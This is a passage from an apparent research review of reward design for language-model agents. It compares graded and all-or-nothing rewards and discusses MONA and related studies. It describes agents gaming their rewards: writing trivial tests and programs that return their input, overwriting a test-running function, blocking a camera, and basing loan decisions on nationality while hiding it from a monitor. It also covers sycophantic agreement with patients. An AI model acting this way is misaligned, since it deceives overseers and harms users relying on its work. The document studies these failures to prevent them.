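| Abandoned attempts | 22.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Searches per attempt, start and end | 6.5, 6.2 | 6.6, 3.4 | 6.5, 4.3 |
| Tokens per attempt, start and end | 6,380, 6,031 | 6,435, 3,694 | 6,360, 4,730 |

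The figures for searches and tokens come from the one seed that ran for a full pass through the training data, about 310 steps. An attempt counts as abandoned if it uses up its turns or ends without a readable answer. The abandonment rates cover the four test collections that need several linked facts.

Agents trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored worst on exact match with every seed, even though that is what their reward measures. They also scored worst on word overlap and on a lenient test that accepts any response containing the correct answer. The two graded rewards produced results too close to rank.

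The difference seems to have come from abandoned attempts, which always score zero. The all-or-nothing agents abandoned far more attempts than the others, but when they did finish, they answered about as well. Among completed attempts with two searches, the most successful number for every reward, they scored 0.386, compared with 0.378 for word overlap and 0.341 for the floored reward. This comparison is rough because the groups contain different questions.

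At the start of training, more than 60% of attempts ran into the token limit, and these attempts almost never contained an answer. The all-or-nothing reward gives zero for a wrong answer and for running out of tokens, while the word-overlap reward often gives some credit for a finished answer. That credit gives the agent a reason to stop searching and answer, although none of the rewards includes a term for length. By the end of training, both graded rewards had reduced the share of attempts cut off at the limit to about 1%. With the all-or-nothing reward, it was still 10%, 14% and 36% in the three runs. The shorter attempts used less computation but were not inherently more accurate. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more also scored higher.

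### Why the floored reward gave the highest scores

Training rewards alone were a misleading guide to how well these agents performed. On the longest seed, the floored reward peaked at 0.358, compared with 0.314 for word overlap and 0.216 for all-or-nothing. Yet its agent had the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, at 20.5%, compared with 21.9% for word overlap and 21.6% for all-or-nothing.

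The extra reward came from well-formed wrong answers, which earned at least 0.1 even if they contained no correct word. In the first steps of training, all three agents produced exact matches in 4.5 to 4.8% of attempts, but their average rewards were already 0.113 for the floored reward, 0.072 for word overlap and 0.045 for all-or-nothing. Under the floored reward, a policy that answered every question with well-formed nonsense would earn 0.1 per attempt.

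The agents did not settle for that, because a partly correct answer usually earns much more. For one seed, valid answers rose from 89.3% with the plain word-overlap reward to 98.2% with the floor, while exact matches rose by 0.9 percentage points. Most of the newly valid answers were therefore still wrong. The floor can only separate attempts while some of them lack a valid answer. That share fell from about 72% at the start to about 1% at the end, when the floor barely affected the advantages.

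### Doubts about the search-agent result

Jayadas and colleagues did not log the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not confirm that a lack of signal caused the difference. The calculation above makes this explanation plausible. With groups of five and an initial success rate of just under 5%, at least 77% of the all-or-nothing groups would have provided no signal at first. Even at the peak success rate of about 22%, about 30% would have provided none. The training updates were also smallest under the all-or-nothing reward for every seed, which fits the explanation. If it is right, larger groups might have solved the problem without partial credit, but the researchers did not try them.

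The experiment also used only three seeds. If the rewards made no difference, a particular reward chosen in advance would still have a 3.7% chance of coming last on all three seeds, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint on the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the scores. They consider only the largest gap, 6.9 percentage points between all-or-nothing and word overlap on the third seed, to be clearly bigger than this effect.

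That gap shrank when training continued to about step 310. The all-or-nothing run on the third seed rose from 0.249 to 0.318, slightly ahead of the floored run (0.309) but still behind the word-overlap run (0.352). Sparse rewards may therefore just have slowed learning, and longer training might have closed more of the gap.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking with larger models in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*. They trained search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using PPO instead of GRPO. At 7 billion, the agent trained with the word-overlap reward had an exact-match score of 0.391, compared with 0.422 for the agent trained with the all-or-nothing reward. The word-overlap agent even scored lower on word overlap, 0.471 compared with 0.496. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed fairly stable, but it increasingly gave no answer.

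Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing answer earning the same zero as a wrong one. This explanation is incomplete, because the all-or-nothing reward also gives both zero and did not cause the collapse. They fixed the collapse by subtracting 0.1 from the word-overlap reward if the agent had not searched and another 0.1 if it had not answered, which raised the score to 0.429. The smaller model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.288 with word overlap, 0.297 with all-or-nothing and 0.321 with word overlap plus penalties.

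The small agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained kept answering under the plain word-overlap reward. Nobody has established why the two studies' results differ, and the studies differed in model size, model generation and training algorithm. In both cases, the designers could discourage missing answers by rewarding a wrong answer just 0.1 more than no answer.

Partial credit has a mixed record in programming too. Li and colleagues found that rewarding the share of tests passed reduced the number of groups without a signal, but did not reliably improve programming performance over rewarding only complete success. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Two programs in the same group may each pass some of the tests for different reasons, and the resulting updates can conflict and cancel out. Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to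 counting every test equally when some are much harder than others, and they weight the tests to correct for this. The scores in a group therefore need to be higher for attempts that are closer to the goal, as well as different from each other.

### Can partial credit make a rare behaviour learnable?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes a language model better at choosing among things it could already do. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that this limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. They tested this by controlling how often a model produced the desired behaviour before reinforcement learning began. They kept each original model and made two variants, one with extra training on that behaviour and one trained to avoid it.

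The first task was to produce an exact film quotation. The all-or-nothing reward required the full quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The graded reward used *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If $D$ is this distance and $n$ is the length of the longer string, the reward is $1 - D/n$. A 70-character output that needs 14 changes to match a 70-character quotation would earn 0.8.

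Their second task was a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117. A separate language model checked each finished attempt for five milestones, such as finding the relationship between $x$ and $y$. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later ones worth more to discourage the model being trained from settling for the easy ones. A correct answer earned 1. Attempts lost points for repeating steps and for omitting the required answer format. Clay and colleagues call this scorer a process reward model, but it gives a graded reward for the whole attempt, and only at the end.

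The table gives the success rates before and after training.

| Task and starting model | Before | All-or-nothing | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B trained to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

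Partial credit made a large difference to behaviours that were rare but present in the initial samples. The maths model's success rate rose to 92%, and some of its solutions took a different approach from the worked solution the researchers had used in the extra training. Models did not learn behaviours that were absent from the initial samples under either reward, including the quotation in every model trained to avoid it. This result is narrower than the paper's claim that dense rewards can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the starting model.

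The edit-distance reward probably failed in those cases because small gains in matching characters did not lead towards the quotation. A lack of signal is a less likely explanation, since the reward gives different scores to almost any two wrong sentences. Edit distance can also hold back a model that starts out strong. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with extra training on the quotation produced fewer exact matches under the graded reward than under the all-or-nothing one, probably because near misses already earned most of the graded reward. The corresponding version of Qwen3-8B reached 100% under both rewards.

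The starting rate alone does not determine whether an all-or-nothing reward is enough. The 7-billion-parameter models in the two tasks began at similar rates, 3.5% and 3.9%, but this reward was enough for the quotation and not for the maths problem. The maths result also comes from a single problem, on which the researchers both trained and tested the model. They knew its solution and could write milestones for it, which is much harder to do for thousands of different tasks.

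The maths model trained to avoid the answer shows how partial credit can mislead a designer. Its average graded reward rose to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the fixed reward for answering 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice. The same average could therefore mean that the model learned nearly the whole method or only a wrong number that earns partial credit.

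### Restoring the signal without partial credit

Designers can also keep the all-or-nothing reward and change which groups of attempts the learner trains on. Koyluoglu sorted maths problems by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, tracked which categories currently gave mixed results, and drew more problems from those. Training raised accuracy from 37.5% to 41.6% with randomly chosen problems and to 42.9% with this method. On a programming task that rewarded only passing every test, the method increased the gain from training by about 28%. An older method, which generates the attempts first and discards groups that all succeed or all fail, needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy in maths.

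Choosing which problems to train on cannot help with a problem the model never solves, because every group of attempts at it will fail. Liu and colleagues therefore added a correct worked solution to each group as if the model had written it. The solution always earns a higher reward than the failures, so training makes its steps more likely. On the price problems where all three models had ended up always answering "Unknown", the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved most, scoring 99.3% on both the answerable half and the unanswerable half. The other two solved 39.4% and 22.9% of the answerable problems. Starting with easier problems instead worked about as well for the 1.7-billion model and much better for the 3-billion one, but the smallest model still answered "Unknown" every time. Inserted solutions show the model the intended method directly, but the designer needs one for every problem,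 whereas a graded reward only requires a way to tell better failures from worse ones.

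## The case that timing matters most: how far back credit for a result reaches

Uesato and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that judging each action separately discourages tampering with later feedback. Their argument suggests that the number of rewards matters less than how far back the credit for each one reaches. An agent rewarded at every step can still learn to use one step to make the next easier to score if training credits the earlier action with the later reward.

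In the invented task, the Loop strategy depends on this kind of credit. Turning back after a checkpoint earns no reward, but it lets the agent make another rewarded crossing. Training that credits each action only with its own immediate reward doesn't reinforce the turn, so the agent learns to loop only if the turn also gets credit for the crossing that follows.

### Single-step and multi-step hacks

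*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent earns a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, such as a user's reply. A chatbot that flatters a user in one message therefore commits a single-step hack, while an agent that disables a sensor and later does something the sensor would have stopped commits a multi-step one.

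Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also end in a situation that the overseer does not understand. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the hack, so this approach fails for hacks they miss.

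### How MONA limits credit

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method meant to prevent multi-step hacks that nobody can detect. It changes the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning in two ways. Ordinary training looks for the action $a$ in each situation $s_i$ that maximises the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards up to the last step $T$:

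$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right)$$

The sum is what allows a later reward to reinforce an earlier action. MONA first removes it, which has the same effect as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i, a)$$

An agent trained this way would learn little about tasks that need preparation. In the invented task, it would learn to cross a checkpoint directly in front of it, but not to walk the unpaid stretch to the next one. MONA therefore adds an approval reward $r^A$ to the immediate reward, now written $r^I$:

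$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

The approval reward is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, and can take as long as it needs. Its estimate must not depend on what actually happens after the action. An overseer that approved each step towards a checkpoint the agent has not yet crossed would let the agent learn Finish without giving it a reason to turn back.

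The agent still acts over many steps and can still carry out a long plan, but each action is credited only with the reward from its own step. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues collect whole episodes as usual, split them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and apply a standard training update.

The MONA paper describes the effect with a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow from each quantity to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts when training judges the action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. By the paper's theorem, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all these states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only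 the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. Later rewards are still in the diagram, but they don't count when training judges the present action, so the paths to them create no incentive.

The theorem is about the agent's incentives and does not guarantee how it will behave. A MONA agent may still carry out a multi-step hack by accident or because of habits it had before training. It also still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

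### Easy tests followed by easy code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same step rewards, including any approval, and differed only in the optimisation horizon. The comparison therefore holds constant the number of rewards, how finely they grade success and what they measure.

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. This imitates a situation where developers cannot check the work themselves and rely on the agent to help define success. A second model scored each test 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's tests that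 it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program.

A made-up example shows how the horizon can change which tests training favours. Suppose thorough tests earn an average score of 1 and the agent's program passes 70% of them, while easy tests earn 0.9 and the program passes them all. The score for writing tests is multiplied by 0.1. Leaving out smaller terms, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the easy ones with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares only the test-writing rewards, 0.1 and 0.09, so it favours thorough tests.

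The researchers trained ten seeds with each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it used the already sorted list 1 to 5 in every test and wrote a program that simply returned its input. Later in training, its programs tended to return a fixed value. The MONA agent's program for the sorting problem did sort the list. The ordinary agent earned higher returns but did worse on high-quality tests that it never saw. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

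*Process supervision* originally meant something close to MONA, according to David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still maximising their sum. The ordinary agent received this second kind of training and still hacked, despite the reward for the intermediate step.

The experiment is better evidence about hacking than about how much a capable model can learn with a short horizon. Gemini had already trained extensively on similar problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, ordinary training still produced the multi-step hack and MONA still avoided it, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

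Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked why the MONA agent did not write easy tests anyway, since an easy test is valid and correct and should score as well as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the model started with a tendency to write more varied tests, and that the scoring model probably gave such tests higher scores even though it had not been told to. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. In the invented calculation, equal test scores would not train a MONA agent towards either kind of test, and a scorer that gave easy tests higher scores would teach it to write them. The short horizon removes the later program's influence on the tests, but for training to discourage the set-up for a hack, the overseer must still score it lower than honest work.

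### A forbidden attribute in loan decisions

The second environment split a loan decision into two steps. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. It was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a separate model subtracted points for any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

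Over five seeds for each method, MONA agents reached roughly that limit, while ordinary agents exceeded it. Both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty, which stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To test whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers swapped it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the rewarded decision. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward did not. The ordinary agents' decisions therefore depended on nationality, which their summaries did not mention.

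The researchers also tested how closely the two steps worked together by giving the agent's summaries to an unchanged copy of the original model and letting it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent. Later, the agent did much better than the copy, so its way of reading the summaries had adapted to its way of writing them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination and then a genuinely multi-step one.

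The monitor seems to have contributed little to this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it, which the researchers attribute to the model's tendencies before training.

*Do models say what they learn?*, presented as incomplete research, reports a related result from a variant of the task. A chat model with 7 billion parameters learned to base loan decisions entirely on attributes such as nationality or gender, but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. The MONA experiment compared horizons while keeping the summary and decision rewards the same, and the hidden dependence appeared only when credit for the decision reached back to the summary.

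### Blocking the camera

In the third environment, the researchers could vary the horizon more widely. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

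Under this reward, blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, because the second box earns 1 point and each extra step subtracts 0.01. No episode is that long, so an agent that considers the whole episode should always block the camera when it can. The intended behaviour is better only for an agent whose horizon is too short to include the second box.

The researchers computed policies for horizons from 1 step to the full 50. Without approval, agents with very short horizons failed the task because no reward was near enough to guide them. Somewhat longer horizons produced the intended behaviour, but even longer ones led the agent to block the camera. With accurate approval, even the one-step agent behaved as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still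 performed well without hacking.

The range of safe horizons depends on how long the hack takes. In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who does not know what hacks exist cannot calculate this limit in advance.

A horizon can separate the two behaviours here only because the intended one takes fewer steps. In the invented task, Fake takes 2 steps and Finish takes 12, so any horizon long enough for Finish is also long enough for Fake, and the discount that shortened the horizon made Fake the better strategy. For a short horizon to work there, an overseer would also have to approve of honest progress and give false reports a low score.

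The researchers also used the grid to test whether MONA merely keeps agents from discovering hacks. They started training with a neural-network policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Preventing discovery cannot explain that result, since the agent already knew the hack.

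The approval in these experiments came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which a designer would not normally have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used approval from trained classifiers instead. Heath also checked the original comparison against the data Farquhar and colleagues had released, but did not repeat their full training runs.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
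|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to hack it. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one seed. Longer training might have produced either the intended behaviour or the hack.

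Heath's classifiers also needed examples of the hack, which MONA is supposed to do without. One classifier predicted the probability of intended behaviour, the other predicted the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two. The second had to be trained on examples of the hack, so this version could not protect against a hack that nobody had recognised.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

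If the overseer calculates approval from results, the approval can reintroduce the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen decision-making model and using the reward for its decision as approval, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. They still optimised the agent one step at a time, but its summaries again led to decisions that depended on nationality. The agent could influence the frozen model's decisions, so it no longer needed to coordinate with its own later ones.

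The paper orders kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether the action would help them complete the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive kind, since the overseer has to know how to finish the task. In a less restrictive kind, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, the overseer judges how useful the action looks if the agent continues. An overseer who simulates the rest of the episode gives up more of the protection, and one who runs the real episode and scores its result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

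The same dependence limits the mathematical guarantees for MONA's performance. If the approval equals the future return an expert would earn from that point, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the highest future return possible under the original reward, MONA finds an optimal policy for that reward, and this policy will hack if the reward favours hacking.

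People can also base their approval on outcomes they imagine. Filan raised with Lindner an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had questioned short-sighted training in 2020. In this objection, an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book that an AI system is writing and correctly predicts that the finished book will sell well, but does not realise that it will be propaganda. The overseer approves of the paragraph, so training reinforces the start of a bad long-term plan.

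Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when an overseer foresees a high reward but not the bad way the agent would earn it. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve the steps that set it up, and one who sees how the agent would get it can object. Lindner accepted that the problem could happen, particularly with a prediction market, where some traders might recognise that a hack would earn a high reward. He thought it less likely with a human judge, because a person who can predict the result will often understand how the agent would get it. He also argued that training would seldom find such a plan, since each early step would have to look better to the overseer than ordinary work. None of the experiments used human overseers, so they do not settle the disagreement.

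### Single-step hacks and the cost of caution

MONA does not protect against a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Lindner said that this sometimes happened, more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and that the length penalty was meant to prevent it. He argued that hacks within a step are easier to detect because they give the agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer.

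That argument depends on the size of a step. A step could be one message or a whole day of an agent's work. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. That step might be short for a very capable system, though nobody knows how short.

Short steps do not fix a flawed reward. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, describes a problem that short horizons can make worse. Long-term well-being is slow to appear and hard to measure, so developers reward each reply for qualities such as engagement or helpfulness. A model can then earn more by agreeing with a distressed user and continuing the conversation than by interrupting it. Each agreeable reply is a single-step hack, and MONA would reinforce it unless the overseer rated the interruption higher.

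MONA's other drawback is that an agent limited to plans whose value its overseer recognizes may miss better ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's "Move 37" would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. In 2025, they proposed MONA mainly for later systems whose plans people might be unable to judge. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose hacks they thought developers could still find and correct.

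Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was a good example. Expert commentators found it strange but did not dismiss it, and they might have given it some approval. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it could surpass that player. Lindner expected MONA systems to become better than their overseers in many fields because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. Neither knew how large the gain would be. Lindner also said that the project had not produced the realistic demonstrations the team had hoped for, partly because training language models over several turns was much harder when the work began.

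### Changing how later rewards combine

Limiting the horizon is one way to change credit without changing the rewards. Another is to keep later rewards but combine them differently, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) did in *Stop Summation*. They trained language models in mathematics with a learned scorer that rated every reasoning step. Standard training credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, while their method credits it with the lowest of those scores and gives no credit to steps after the lowest-scoring one.

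Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. With no discount, the first step gets credit of 1.1 under the sum, even though the solution ends in a mistake. Under the minimum, it gets −0.6. The sum also lets a model increase its return by adding steps that score well, much as Loop adds crossings. In the experiments, models trained with the sum learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost immediately. Models trained with the minimum performed about as well as models trained on rule-checked answers, after about 30% as many training steps.

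These results support the view that the credit rule can matter more than the number of rewards, since both methods used the same scorer at every step. They do not specifically support short horizons, because under the minimum rule a bad score late in a solution affects the credit for even the first step. Some hacking remained under this rule, and adding a small share of rule-checked rewards reduced it further and produced the best model.

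### When a short horizon is not short in practice

Setting the discount factor to 0 does not always produce a short-sighted agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards should therefore never cooperate. One that does is giving up reward now to get more later, as an agent does when it sets up a multi-step hack.

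A simple policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, almost always passed this test. But when the researchers trained many such agents together and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, the agents often cooperated, because the selection favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A developer who trains several short-sighted agents and keeps the one with the highest total return selects in a similar way.

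Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. The estimate for cooperation therefore included a benefit that the previous move had caused. Krueger and colleagues largely solved both problems by moving agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's investment benefited a different agent. This remedy did not work well in their simulation of news recommendations.

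Even a horizon that works as intended prevents only some strategies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers systems that can change what their users want. If changing a user's preferences takes at least ten steps, an agent with a five-step horizon cannot learn to do it for the later reward. A shorter horizon also makes such influence less worthwhile, since the agent gives up reward while changing the preferences and has less time to recover it. But the agent can still learn to influence users in ways that increase its total reward within five steps.

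### Longer tasks and credit from the final result

Agents now work on much longer tasks than the two-step exercises in the MONA experiments. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents and found that it increased with the size of the program they had to write, both on average and in the worst tenth of cases. More capable models hacked less but still did it. The benchmark varies task length, not the optimisation horizon, so it cannot show whether credit that reaches far back caused the hacking. Larger programs also have more interacting parts, which gives an agent more ways to pass the visible tests without meeting the full specification.

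Much of the work on training such agents aims to extend credit to earlier steps. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model estimate how much each action contributed to a successful outcome, then uses the estimates to adjust the credit for each step. Like MONA, this gives the agent feedback on individual steps, but the feedback depends on the eventual result, which MONA's overseer must ignore. If the success came from a hack, accurate credit would reinforce the step that set up the hack.

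## The case that density matters little: starting behaviour and reachable shortcuts

A reward can reinforce a hack only after the agent has tried it. Some researchers therefore focus less on how designers arrange rewards and more on the policy at the start of training. In their view, the outcome depends mainly on what that policy already tends to do, whether it ever finds a shortcut, and how much more reward the shortcut earns than doing the task as intended. Reward density matters only if it changes one of these factors.

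*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general version of this view. The more a pattern of thinking leads to behaviour that training selects, the more training favours that pattern, but the result also depends on how likely the pattern was beforehand. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that the reward can only evaluate behaviour that the agent explores.

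Some earlier results fit this view. Clay and colleagues' models never learned a film quotation that was absent from their first samples, whichever reward they received. In the loan task, ordinary agents hid their use of nationality even in the run that accidentally rewarded them for mentioning it.

### Partial credit in a coding task with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing every test. The model could hack the task by redefining the function that runs the tests, so that a wrong program passed. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it on examples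 of it.

The researchers used GRPO for 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct solutions. In an appendix, they replaced the 3 points for passing every test with credit proportional to the number of tests passed.

Hacking became common slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the first hack came no later. The final level of hacking barely differed, and the models trained with partial credit solved slightly more problems at the end.

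It makes sense that partial credit did not delay the first hack. Reward cannot reinforce a hack until it occurs, so when it first appears depends mostly on how often the model produces it by chance. With 256 attempts per step, a hack that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts appears about once every 39 steps.

Partial credit can affect how strongly training reinforces a hack once the model finds it. The first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage under partial credit, which Wong and colleagues attribute to a higher average reward. The higher average cannot fully explain this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 is a hack that earns 1 and the other 15 all earn the same lower amount. The hack's advantage is then 3.87 whether the others earn 0 or 0.5. If the others average 0.5 but vary with a standard deviation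 of 0.2, the hack's advantage falls to about 2.05. Partial credit therefore weakens reinforcement of the hack mainly when it gives better honest attempts higher rewards than worse ones.

The experiment varies how reward is graded, not how often it arrives. It also doesn't test the belief that rewarding intermediate steps leaves less room for hacking. Partial credit comes from the same test function that the hack replaces, so a successful hack earns full marks under either grading rule. Ten seeds may be too few to detect a modest delay, and Wong and colleagues describe the results as unclear.

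### Two runs that produced uselessly long responses

Partial credit also caused a failure unrelated to the loophole. In two runs, the model's responses suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit. One used a version of the task with the loophole removed. Wong and colleagues saw no such growth when they used the all-or-nothing reward and left the rest of the training unchanged.

Their main explanation is that an attempt's advantage depends on the other attempts in its group. On a problem where most attempts pass nearly every test, a program that passes half of them gets a strongly negative advantage. On a problem where every attempt fails, a long, useless response scores about as badly as the others, so its advantage is close to zero. Training discourages the half-working program more than the useless response, so useless responses become relatively more common.

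A known bias in GRPO may have contributed. The method averages the penalty for a bad response over its tokens, so each token of a long response gets a smaller penalty. The researchers think this mattered less, because the same bias is present with all-or-nothing rewards.

### Easier problems reduced hacking

Changing the problems had a much clearer effect than changing the grading. Wong and colleagues replaced some of the original training problems to make two easier sets of the same size. The starting model solved 20% of the original, hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

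All ten runs on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, all four runs that avoided hacking would fall in the easy group about 4% of the time. Runs on the easy set also started hacking about 70 steps later on average, and their trained models solved about 4 percentage points more of the shared test problems.

Slower learning doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers continued the easy runs to 800 steps, and the rates of hacking and of correct solutions hardly changed. They did not extend the runs on harder problems.

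Easier problems and partial credit both raise the average reward for honest work, but only easier problems can remove the incentive to hack. An honest solution to an easy problem earns as much as a hack, so if all 16 attempts at a problem would succeed honestly, replacing one with a hack gains nothing. With partial credit, a program that passes most of the tests on a hard problem still earns less than a hack.

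A second task shows why the comparison with honest work matters. Wong and colleagues trained the same model to answer medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is correct half of the time. An answer earned 1 point if it agreed with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. The model learned to agree with patients, although answering every question correctly would have earned more points.

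The reward rule makes this less surprising. Always agreeing earns an average of 0.75 points per question, because it earns 1 point on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest. A model that ignores the suggestions and never agrees with a wrong one must answer more than 75% of the questions correctly to do better. The model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, so it could learn to always agree, but it could not learn enough medicine to answer every question correctly.

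### A hack and honest work as competing strategies

A simple model shows how the size of this difference in reward affects the spread of a hack. Suppose every attempt is either a hack or honest work, and let $p$ be the probability of a hack. The *replicator equation*, which biologists developed to describe how common different types become in a population, sets each strategy's growth rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. For the hack, this gives:

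$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = r_{\text{hack}} - \bar{r}$$

Honest work follows the same rule with its own reward. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the average $\bar r$. What remains is the growth of the *log-odds*, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to honest attempts:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = r_{\text{hack}} - r_{\text{honest}}$$

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes log-odds as the natural coordinates for this equation. If the two rewards stay constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line, while the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

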